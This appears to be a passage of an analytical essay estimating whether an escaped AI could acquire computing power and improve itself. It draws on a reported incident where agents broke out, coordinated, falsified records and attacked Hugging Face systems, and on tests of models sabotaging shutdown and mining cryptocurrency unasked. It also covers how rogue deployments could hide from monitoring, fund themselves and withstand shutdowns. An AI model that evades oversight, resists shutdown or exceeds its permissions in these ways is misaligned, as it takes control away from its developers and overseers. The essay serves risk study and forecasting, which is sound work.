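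METR uses "successor" in a different sense from the one used here. The agent that started the message board sent its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then coordinated hundreds of others. Nobody trained a new model, but what the agents had learned passed between models. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access. An escaped system could therefore benefit from its predecessors' work without anyone building a successor model.

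### Whether shared tools count as self-improvement

The July agents improved themselves under Ord's broad definition, which includes a system improving its own harness. The message board served as a shared memory, and the agents added ways to send large files, rules for pausing or vetoing one another's plans, personal mailboxes and automatic logs. The first mailbox, created on 9 July, never received a message. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, and by the afternoon of 10 July others were copying it. On 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys for checking signatures and sent 429 signed messages.

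None of this changed the model's weights. If OpenAI had restarted the same agents without the message board, they would have been exactly as capable as before. The gain was in what the agents could do as a group, which matters when estimating total research output but hardly at all when comparing the best single models.

The improvement would be recursive only if better tools also sped up work on the next ones. There are signs of this in one project, where more than a dozen agents improved on one another's published code over about three days and nearly a hundred tried the results. METR judges that the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But the investigators found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted. By 13 July the group still had no general way to fool the scorer.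 Agents overwrote one another's work, and some confidently but wrongly predicted the next wave of restarts from very little data. Nobody has measured whether the group's progress accelerated.

The agents' concern for "the collective" is closer to a motive for self-improvement than the tools are. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own task and began to look for whatever might be useful to the group. One observed, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Making the group more capable had started as a way to get a score, but it became most of what these agents did.

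The agents also took on goals from one another. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. A goal that only a few agents start with could spread through a group this way. Suppose one agent in a thousand would suggest training a successor. If the agents decided independently, a group of 1,200 would have about a 70 per cent chance of containing at least one such agent. The real figure could be much lower, because copies of the same model are far from independent. However, some of the July agents did refuse what most accepted. An estimator should therefore consider what a group's most influential members might propose as well as what a typical member wants.

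### How far the behaviour was from a takeover

Cotra wrote in August that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover that starts with control of the AI company. This was her impression of how far the agents' behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not a probability. Earlier cheating typically involved one agent editing a file so that its program would pass a test. The July agents pursued research projects over days, and Cotra thinks they would have kept going for weeks.

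Her takeover scenario begins with agents that face impossible tasks. They gain the ability to launch other agents and use it to start a second group, unknown to any human, to find better ways to cheat. The group might have between 100 and 10,000 members and use a small share of the company's computing power. The company finishes a new model every few weeks, and the group recruits each one or interferes with its training to make it loyal. Meanwhile, the company hands over more of its work to AI, until the group controls the development of future models. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on those models too.

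In this story the group gets more capable mainly because the company keeps doing research. The group needs a motive to persist and recruit, but it doesn't have to be interested in AI research for its own sake. Cotra suggests that the motive to persist could evolve, because groups that happen to keep themselves going are the ones that remain, whatever their original purpose. This seems plausible for groups that last through many generations of agents. The July group offers little evidence for it, because many of its most important members stopped running within four days.

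OpenAI's technical report gives a more limited interpretation, describing an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents happened to coincide. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that used more reasoning were also more likely to join. OpenAI later found in tests that the harness and instructions used for customers could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The security company Recorded Future is also sceptical of the more dramatic accounts, and in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* it blames the way people managed the system.

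The incident was more of an outlier in scale than in the behaviour behind it. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages during training since May, and training had rewarded some of this. Cotra mentions an agent on a biology task that also broke out and cheated, because a tool it needed didn't exist. She concludes that it is clearer that the impossibility of the tasks mattered than that the hacking theme did. Ordinary users also set impossible tasks, usually without realising it. Giving the same model other kinds of impossible task would test her conclusion, but OpenAI has locked the model away.

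Neither side claims that the July agents wanted to take over the company. They disagree about what a more capable group with the same desire for a score would do. Cotra's answer depends on agents being able to launch more agents and recognizing that this would be useful. It seems likely that they would recognize this, since the July agents looked for almost every other kind of useful resource. But getting more copies falls far short of training a better model, and the incident provides much less evidence for that step.

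### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

The incidents at other companies make it harder to blame one model or one faulty test, especially since METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. The incidents do not show that any of those systems tried to improve itself, so the number of breakouts is not a count of self-improvement attempts.

Alibaba reported a clearer case of an agent taking computing power. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the company's researchers, describes how ROME, an agent they were training, used some of its assigned chips to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to. This took computing power away from ROME's own training, though mining could in principle be a first step towards self-improvement, since money can buy hardware. The researchers described the mining as a side effect of training by trial and error. The case shows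 that an agent may divert computing power unasked, but not that ROME had any plan for the proceeds.

Tests of self-preservation also suggest that models prioritise finishing their tasks. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research gave models simple problems to solve and warned them that the computer was about to shut down. Several sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, in some set-ups up to 97 per cent of the time, and some did so even when told not to interfere. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Some of the July agents, by contrast, gave up their own runs. Both behaviours make sense if the systems treat running time as a means of finishing their tasks.

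Tests of self-replication reveal less about motive. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures whether models can carry out the separate steps of copying themselves when told to. A model with a high score may be able to copy itself, but the test doesn't measure whether it would do so without instructions.

### Using the evidence in an estimate

The July incident should raise the estimated chance that an escaped system improves its harness, particularly if it runs for days alongside other agents. It is weaker evidence about whether such a system would train a successor, because the agents had no obvious way to train one. The absence of any attempt is informative only if the agents could have made one and someone would have noticed.

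The previous section used an invented figure of about 16 per cent for the chance that an escaped system tries to build a successor. If agents inclined to try would have left a sign in the July transcripts 30 per cent of the time, and other agents would have left a misleading sign 2 per cent of the time, finding no sign lowers the estimate from 16 to about 12 per cent. If the agents had had the means to train a model, and a targeted search would have caught 90 per cent of those inclined to try, finding nothing would lower it from 16 to about 2 per cent. A new search of the existing transcripts would therefore be worth doing, although it couldn't make up for the agents' lack of means to train a model.

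The estimate would rise a good deal if agents launched further agents as soon as they could, or if they kept gathering resources after finishing their task, which would suggest that their motive extends beyond the score. An unprompted attempt to fine-tune a model would be the most direct evidence. The estimate should fall if agents with access to weights and training hardware repeatedly left them alone, or if agents stopped once they had the score they wanted. The July agents never believed they had succeeded, so their behavior doesn't show whether they would have stopped.

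Which rate to use also depends on how a system escaped. Over 90 per cent of the agents already on the message board joined the attack, but if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6 per cent of them. Agents that get out are disproportionately the persistent ones with large budgets, so those on the board are the better guide to a system that escaped through its own efforts. The rate among all agents may be a closer match for stolen weights, which didn't have to find their own way out.

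Tests can make a system's behaviour look worse or better than it would be elsewhere. The July agents worked with reduced safeguards on a task that invited hacking, so they probably behaved worse than the same models would in ordinary use. But their budgets ran out, so they had little reason to put resources into anything slow. They also wrote their plans openly in their chains of thought, which a system that expected people to read its reasoning might not do. Some had already learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions. METR found this in about 7 per cent of transcripts, always as small and fairly obvious tests, but couldn't rule out subtler cases.

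OpenAI's hundredfold reduction in misbehaviour may not hold for uncontrolled systems, because it came from a harness and instructions that the company controls. A rogue deployment could launch copies without them, and a system on outside hardware could rewrite them. For those systems, the rate of misbehaviour without the customer safeguards is probably a better starting point, though it comes from a more artificial test.

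## Estimating how much computing power it could get and keep

How much computing power an escaped system can get and keep depends mostly on who pays for it. Copies on outside hardware have to cover their own costs or find someone who will, so estimating how much they could hold means comparing their income with rent and losses. Copies hidden on the developer's machines run at the company's expense until the company notices, so the estimate depends on how much hardware they could take and how long they would have it.

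### From one machine to a million workers

In 2024, METR published an analysis of the outside case, which it called "rogue replication". In this scenario, copies of a model earn money and spend it on hardware to run more copies, while shutdowns remove some of the machines. The question is whether anything decisive stops this growth before it reaches thousands or even millions of human equivalents. One human equivalent is as much AI work as one person would do in the same time.

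The price of hardware is the easiest quantity to estimate. The research group Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each matching the peak speed of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes two deals that give a rough hourly price. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while the computing power available to it grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. If the average was about a million, OpenAI paid a little under $2 an hour for each. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second data centre, or at most $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent. Prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. A small customer might pay $3 an hour, though the figure could easily be twice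 that.

A frontier-sized model with a trillion one-byte weights would fill the memory of 13 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. Two standard eight-chip servers would hold the model and leave some working memory. At $3 per chip per hour, the servers would cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year.

Those 16 chips could do the work of about 36 people at once. At full speed an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and real programs might reach 30 per cent of that, so the two servers manage about 10¹⁶. The model needs 2 × 10¹² operations for each fragment of text, which gives about 5,000 fragments a second. An agent works in steps, each one a call to the model. If a typical step involves 5,000 fragments, most of them text the agent has to read, the servers complete one step a second, or 3,600 an hour. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* estimates that an hour of human work takes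 50 to 120 steps. At 100 steps, the servers do 36 hours of human work every hour, and each of those 36 hours costs $1.33.

The same essay gives a price of $0.02 to $0.55 per step, so doing an hour of human work would cost between $1 and $66. The $1.33 figure is near the bottom of this range, which is plausible for a system that runs its own weights, keeps its chips busy day and night, and pays no profit margin. It is still optimistic, because agents fail at some tasks and have to repeat others.

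On these assumptions, 1,000 chips supply about 2,250 human equivalents for $26 million a year, no more than many medium-sized businesses spend. A million human equivalents would take about 440,000 chips and nearly $12 billion a year. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in the world at the end of 2025 had about 470,000 H100-equivalents. These figures don't rule out a million, but a system of that size would be one of the industry's biggest customers, and nearly all sellers would ask who the buyer was.

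### Whether it could pay the rent

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that pay for their own operation. The first condition is that expected income over some period at least covers the cost of running the model, along with tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. In the example above, an agent meets this condition by earning $1.33 for work that would take a person an hour. That seems easy, since few people anywhere would work for so little.

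Until at least the spring of 2026, the evidence suggested that AI agents earned little money. Qu and colleagues cite a benchmark in which leading agents completed about 2.5 per cent of freelance projects. They also mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. In a test that Wiblin describes in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as it could, but it made nothing in any of four attempts.

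The blog agent's $200 in earnings would nearly cover its share of the server rental. Two servers cost about $8,060 a week, and an agent that used a thirty-sixth of their capacity would owe $224. But someone has to rent both servers in full, and 36 agents that each published 2,000 posts a week would probably not average $200.

These results are also out of date. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, made major gains in coding and professional work. The earlier failures are therefore evidence only about earlier models. Repeating the $5,000 test with a current model would be cheap and would improve the estimate more than most other research.

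Sceptics object that an escaped system has to bid against every paying user for hosting, and then sell its work in competition with companies that have the same tools and far more money. Better models do not remove this economic objection.

Computing power is scarce, which raises the price for everyone but doesn't keep out a small buyer who pays. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry isn't buying enough to meet demand, even at record levels of spending. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold chips worth about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that 12 to 16 million of those were running. The five developers with the most hardware probably used less than half of that. An escaped AI using 1,000 H100-equivalents would need less than 0.01% of the running total.

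The part about selling work is much stronger. If anyone can rent the same servers and run a comparable model, competition will push the price of the work towards the cost of doing it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, reaches the same conclusion in *On the Loose*, a personal essay published on Hyperdimensional in September 2026. Ball calls running costs the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI, and expects competition to reduce what agents earn from ordinary online work to "subsistence". An escaped system has no owner to pay, so it can keep running on a thin margin, but it can't rent a second machine if it has no margin at all.

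A newly escaped frontier model might earn more for a while because its work is better. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. If the gap is similar for other skills, anyone with two servers could match the escaped model in about half a year. It would have no advantage if its developer were already selling the same model. Once a better open-weight model came out, the escaped model could switch to it, provided it was willing to hand its work to a model with different goals.

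The objection assumes that the system earns its money legally. Ball expects many such agents to turn to crime because it sometimes pays better. Ball has also met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release self-sustaining agents. If a backer were willing to spend $26 million a year, the system wouldn't need to earn any money. Ball doesn't commit to a number of agents. In some of the futures in the essay, independence isn't very profitable and there are few of them, while in others they spread on a vast scale. That range seems to reflect the evidence fairly.

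### Losses to shutdown

If a system runs on a single host, that host can switch it off no matter how much money the system has. Qu and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the system must start new copies faster than others shut them down. The two rates can be close, so a small error in estimating either one can change the forecast from growth to decline.

Suppose each machine earns 25 per cent more than its rent, and adding a machine costs four weeks' rent in advance. If the system spends its whole surplus on more machines, the number it rents grows by about 6 per cent a week and doubles every 11 weeks. Going from 16 chips to 1,000 then takes about 16 months. If hosts shut down 5 per cent of the machines every week, doubling takes more than a year and reaching 1,000 chips takes over six years. If they shut down 10 per cent a week, the number of machines halves every 18 weeks.

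This assumes that the system loses its machines one at a time. The losses may instead come together, because all the copies might use the same payment method, the same few hosts or the same software, and an estimate based on average losses will miss this risk. If each week brings a 5 per cent chance that someone finds the common link and shuts everything down, the system has only a 7 per cent chance of lasting a year, however fast it grows.

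*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down AI systems is fairly straightforward while they run only in data centres, but much harder once they have spread to personal computers, and that tracking them all down may then be impossible. But personal computers are the least useful hardware for self-improvement. A personal computer's graphics card has a small fraction of the memory that a frontier-sized model needs, so dozens of cards would have to share one copy of the model over home internet connections. Training a model across scattered machines is even harder than running one.

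For the same reason, the people trying to stop an escaped system don't have to find every copy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) defines containment as ending a system's ability to spread and operate freely, even if some of it survives. A few slow copies on forgotten machines might last for years with no chance of overtaking the best human-built models. It is therefore better to estimate how much computing power the system still has after a given time, because looking only at whether it survives would overstate the risk of overtaking.

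### Hiding, earning and improving at once

*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that an escaped system has to hide, gather resources and improve itself, and that each task interferes with the others. Large training runs and purchases attract attention, and earning money takes time away from research. The system could alternate between the tasks, but that would be slower, and every other AI project would be advancing in the meantime. It would in effect be another AI start-up, but one that also has to hide who owns it and what it wants.

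A reader of the essay replied that large training runs are easy to keep secret, since the public knows no details of those at several small AI companies. The author accepted the point but added that the companies' data centres presumably know who their customers are. This matters because an escaped system has to satisfy the data centre as well as hide from the public. A start-up can show the data centre a registered company and a named director, but an escaped system would need a false identity or a human to pose as the customer.

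A system with enough hardware can do some of each of the three tasks, so the essay goes too far in calling them mutually exclusive. The share left for research depends on how much more the machines earn than they cost to rent. If they earn 25 per cent more, 80 per cent of them have to earn money to cover the rent on all of them. The other 20 per cent can do research, but then the system can't add machines. If hosts also shut down 5 per cent of the machines each week, replacing them adds a fifth to the weekly rent bill, and 96 per cent of the machines have to earn money. A system with 1,000 chips would then have 40 left for research.

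The conflict is much weaker for a system with a human backer, who could pay the rent and deal with the company renting out the chips. A system on stolen hardware pays no rent, but the hardware's owner has good reason to look for it. Copies on the developer's own hardware don't have to earn money either, so their conflict is almost entirely between hiding and using more chips.

### What METR found inside four companies

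METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) is the best evidence on hidden deployments inside AI companies. It covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how staff used them. The report's conclusions, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises, concern the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

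METR found that agents could take roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for could use, and set up machines to run more agents. Wiblin describes a small foothold with enough computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model. To run outside the company, an AI would also need to get the model's weights out, which would be a separate and harder step. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people have to approve access to the weights.

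In the evidence on motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. The July incident fits this pattern.

The opportunity arose because employees often let agents act with the employees' own permissions, since approving every step would slow the work down. METR concluded that agents at all four companies plausibly had what they needed to start a minimal rogue deployment.

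METR did not expect such a deployment to withstand a determined effort to shut it down or, if it was of any significant size, to survive an active investigation. Wiblin explains that staying hidden for weeks takes a long series of correct decisions, and one bad mistake can end it. Transcripts, bills, network records and machine logs all have to be consistent with one another. Agents perform best when they can try something, see whether it worked and try again, which a hidden deployment rarely allows.

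To test this weakness directly, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model, and collected 16 plans that would have worked against the company's monitoring and 16 that wouldn't. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which plans would work. The most advanced models also had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so people could read their plans. METR judged that the monitors would have caught its researcher almost at once if they could have read the researcher's notes.

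The researcher estimated that if a model took many such actions, the company would catch it within days, or at most weeks. If half of all hidden deployments ended each week, one in 16 would last four weeks and about one in 8,000 would last three months. The real chance of lasting three months is probably higher, because deployments that survive the first few weeks tend to be better hidden. The estimate also assumes that somebody is looking for hidden deployments. METR's conclusion was about active investigations, and agents could already avoid casual oversight.

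METR warned in May that sturdier deployments would become much more plausible within months. The evidence from July is mixed, since OpenAI noticed the takeover of its research cluster the same day but took much longer to notice the message board. For models from late 2026, the estimate of "days or weeks" is probably too short unless the companies' monitoring has improved as quickly as their agents.

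### The holding as a fraction of a developer's

Comparing an escaped system's computing power with a developer's requires figures in the same unit and from the same date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1,743,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025, more than any other developer. The table compares that figure with four possible amounts for an escaped system.

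| Holding at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Fraction of OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden foothold running one frontier-sized model | 16 | 1 in 109,000 |
| Outside hardware rented for about $26 million a year | 1,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Hidden 1 per cent of OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas | 2,500 | 1 in 700 |
| 1 per cent of all AI chips running worldwide | 120,000–160,000 | 1 in 15 to 1 in 11 |

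The second and third rows are the most useful for an estimate. The first row is close to what METR thought possible in early 2026. Renting the computing power in the last row would cost $3 billion to $4 billion a year at $3 an hour, so it would be hard to match a developer by renting.

Even 1 per cent of one data centre is a high estimate of the computing power a hidden deployment could use. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Abilene's capacity in November 2026 at about 824 megawatts, roughly the average power use of San Diego. One per cent of that is about 8 megawatts, and a company short of chips would probably notice that much unexplained use.

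The hidden share and OpenAI's total should be taken from the same date because the totals change so fast. Epoch AI's timeline gives Abilene about a million H100-equivalents by November 2026, so 1 per cent of it is now 10,000. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI's total to grow about fourfold in 2026. If it did, the hidden share is still 1 in 700 of that total, as it was a year earlier. Dividing 10,000 by OpenAI's total from December 2025 gives 1 in 170, which makes the share look four times larger than it was then.

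The uncertainty about OpenAI's total matters much less than the uncertainty about the escaped system's own holding. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the total runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million, so a holding of 1,000 would be between 1/1,250 and 1/2,190 of it. An estimate of the escaped system's holding could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so an estimator should spend most of their effort on that figure.

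For self-improvement, the hardware available for research matters more than the total. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its computing power for research and training, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents, and the rest to serve customers. An outside system with 1,000 chips that has to earn its rent can use 200 for research if it loses no machines, about 1/4,400 of what OpenAI has for research and training. The hidden deployment at Abilene pays no rent and can use all 2,500 of its chips, about 1/350 of OpenAI's amount.

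The outside system can still get more research computing in total if it lasts longer. A hidden deployment that lasts a week gets 420,000 chip-hours of research, while an outside system that lasts a year gets about 1.75 million with less than a tenth as many research chips. OpenAI's research and training use the first amount in about half an hour and the second in two hours. If a backer paid the outside system's rent, all 1,000 chips could do research for the whole year, and the total would equal about ten hours of OpenAI's research and training.

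## Calculating how fast capability could grow

An escaped system can use its spare machines to make its software more efficient, which lets the same machines run more AI researchers. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the one before. Progress speeds up if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work. For simplicity, the calculation assumes for now that research takes only thinking, with no delays from experiments, training runs or the need for human judgement.

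In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double software efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second and third doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Between these cases, if each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, every doubling takes two months and progress neither speeds up nor slows down.

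### The growth equation

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Applied to AI software, it is

*dA/dt* = *δ* × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

Here *A* is software efficiency, *L* is the amount of research labour, and *dA/dt* is how much *A* rises per unit of time. The constant *δ* (delta) sets how productive each researcher is.

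The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding, the tendency of researchers to duplicate one another's work as their number grows. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2<sup>0.6</sup>).

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of fixed size would improve the software by the same percentage every month. Each time software efficiency doubles, that rate of improvement falls by about 24 per cent if β is 0.4 and by about 43 per cent if β is 0.8.

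When AIs do all the research, the amount of labour depends on the software itself. With computing power *C*, research labour is *L* = *C* × *A*, since doubling either the chips or the software efficiency doubles the number of researchers. Ord notes that this formula leaves out human researchers. That is a simplification for a company, but it fits an escaped system well. Substituting it into the equation gives

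*dA/dt* = *δ* × *C*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = *δ* × *C*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

On fixed hardware, the growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Either way, each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to software research, or how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To see why, suppose human researchers improve software at a steady percentage rate. By the first equation, that rate is *δ* × *L*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>, so *L*<sup>λ</sup> and *A*<sup>β</sup> must grow in proportion. When *L* doubles, *L*<sup>λ</sup> rises by a factor of 2<sup>λ</sup>, and *A* must double λ/β times for *A*<sup>β</sup> to rise by the same factor. Cumulative effort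 doubles at the same pace as *L* when both grow steadily, so the same ratio applies to it. Returns are therefore above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

Many authors write these returns as *r*, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The difference is easy to miss because both are above 1 in the same cases. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the returns are 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2. Putting 1.5 into Ord's equation by mistake would make each doubling take 29 per cent less time than the last, when the correct figure is 13 per cent.

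### Worked cases from a first doubling of six months

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months and λ is 0.6. If β is 0.4, each doubling is about 13 per cent shorter than the last, so the first four take 6, 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months. If β is 0.8, each is about 15 per cent longer, so the first four take 6, 6.9, 7.9 and 9.1 months. The table shows how many times more efficient the software becomes in each case, with steady growth for comparison.

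| Time elapsed | β = 0.8 (returns 0.75) | β = 0.6 (returns 1) | β = 0.4 (returns 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.7 times | 4 times | 4.5 times |
| 2 years | 10 times | 16 times | 38 times |
| 3 years | 24 times | 64 times | 1,800 times |

The three cases are almost impossible to tell apart after a year, because measurements of software efficiency are so rough, but after three years the fastest is about 75 times ahead of the slowest. It is therefore hard to predict a system's long-run progress from its first few months.

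The starting pace depends heavily on the hardware. The growth rate contains *C*<sup>λ</sup>, so with λ = 0.6, a system with a tenth of the chips takes about four times as long for each doubling. In the accelerating case, its first doubling would take two years instead of six months. Having fewer chips doesn't change whether growth accelerates, but a small system with returns well above 1 could still take years to improve much. A large company's doubling time therefore doesn't apply to a system with a few thousand chips.

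The size of the acceleration also depends on λ, so two estimators who agree on the returns can still disagree about the pace. With returns of 1.5, each doubling is 13 per cent shorter than the last if λ is 0.6, but 21 per cent shorter if λ is 1. Forethought ignores crowding in its examples, which amounts to setting λ to 1. Each doubling is then 37 per cent shorter than the last with returns of 3, and 35 per cent longer with returns of 0.7.

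Progress that is slowing down can still be fast. In Forethought's example with returns of 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes longer, but software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### What the estimates of returns rest on

No one can yet measure the returns when AIs do all their own research, so researchers estimate them from human research. They divide the rate at which humans have improved software by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought collected the following estimates, most of them from Epoch AI.

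| Field | Estimated returns | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8–2.4) | Computing power needed for training, 2012–2022 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Efficiency of chess programs |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | Amount of training data needed |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Efficiency of programs for a standard optimisation problem |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | Efficiency of programs for a standard logic problem |
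| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Median efficiency for large problems |

The last row shows how rough these figures can be. The median algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year, giving a ratio of 4. But most programmers don't invent algorithms. The image recognition estimate uses a better measure of effort, the number of researchers in the field, although this misses changes in how good they were. The estimate also measures the computing power needed to train a model, whereas an escaped system would need to reduce the computing power used to run each copy in order to run more of them.

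Forethought then adjusts these figures by judgement. It first raises them to a best guess of 1 to 4, because the data leave out fine-tuning, better harnesses and entirely new abilities. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers got more hardware for experiments every year and an AI on fixed hardware would not. Each adjustment is about a factor of two, which is larger than the gap between most of the measured values and 1, so the data can't settle whether progress would accelerate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds a substantial chance that returns are above 1 for language models, but it also argues that the data are weak, that the models behind these estimates leave out important factors, and that experiments would help more than further estimates of this kind.

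Another weakness is that *A* measures the number of workers but not their ability. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord calls growth in *A* a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since a system could also work on becoming more intelligent.

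Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which here means the share of AI research tasks that AIs can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AIs can't do eventually limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more and more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on both are above 1.

The paper estimates the efficiency returns from published measurements of how quickly the cost of a fixed task falls. It estimates the capability returns from METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. That horizon has doubled every four to seven months. The paper's estimate is 1.07 for the efficiency returns (95 per cent range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the capability returns (range 0.60 to 8.22). Progress keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of simulations that draw from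 these uncertainties.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for almost half of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced lasting acceleration, but 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of this rate differ by about a factor of ten, so better measurements would narrow the forecast more than anything else.

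Tadepalli's 49 per cent applies to a developer with a fixed staff of human researchers, who do whatever the AIs can't. An escaped system has no such staff. In this model, every research task is needed to some degree, so an escaped system would make no progress if it couldn't do one of them and had no one else to do it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test, based on how much AI research productivity rises with each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. By its calculation, progress would keep accelerating on its own if each point raised productivity by at least 15 per cent. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents were launched. AI companies were therefore below the threshold in September 2026, although the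 figure had been rising.

This result is compatible with Forethought's because the two concern different situations. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI tools that help human engineers are enough to sustain acceleration now, while Forethought asks what would happen once AIs did all the research. Forethought's question is closer to an escaped AI's situation, but the evidence on it is much less direct.

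Cunningham and colleagues build on another 2026 paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. That paper extends the growth equation to several technologies that help improve one another, and to an economy that funds more research as it grows. These wider feedback loops could push a whole economy past the threshold even if software research alone would not. They would help an escaped system much less, because most of the extra money and hardware would go to others.

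For an escaped system that can do all of the research itself, returns of 1 seem a reasonable central estimate, with a range from 0.5 to 2. On this estimate, progress is about as likely to accelerate as not.

### From returns to years of progress

Some forecasters express the speed-up as how many years of ordinary progress would fit into one year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, gives about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years' progress in under a year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. The forecast depends on their guesses about the initial jump in speed, the returns, and how far software can improve.

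Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a similar estimate in an August 2026 debate with Dwarkesh Patel, the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. His median estimate is four or five years' worth of AI progress in the year after AIs match the best human experts at AI research. Part of the progress in an ordinary year comes from more hardware, so better methods would have to make up for the extra hardware that four or five ordinary years would bring.

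Greenblatt estimates that difference using GPT-3, a model from 2020. He thinks a developer in 2026 could use the same amount of computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-3 to train a model about as good as the best one from 2023. More than six years of better methods have therefore been worth only about three years of overall progress. He concludes that five years of overall progress would take roughly eight years' worth of better methods.

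The growth equation shows what this would require. Forethought estimates that software efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, so eight years of progress at that rate is 16 doublings, or a 65,000-fold gain. Forethought also guesses that full automation would cut the doubling time to a month or two at first. If the first doubling takes one month, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, all 16 take about seven months. With β at 0.8, they take more than four and a half years. Greenblatt's median is plausible if full automation brings a large initial jump in speed and the returns are at least about 1. However, his estimate is for a company with all its data centres, and an escaped system with far fewer chips would start much more slowly.

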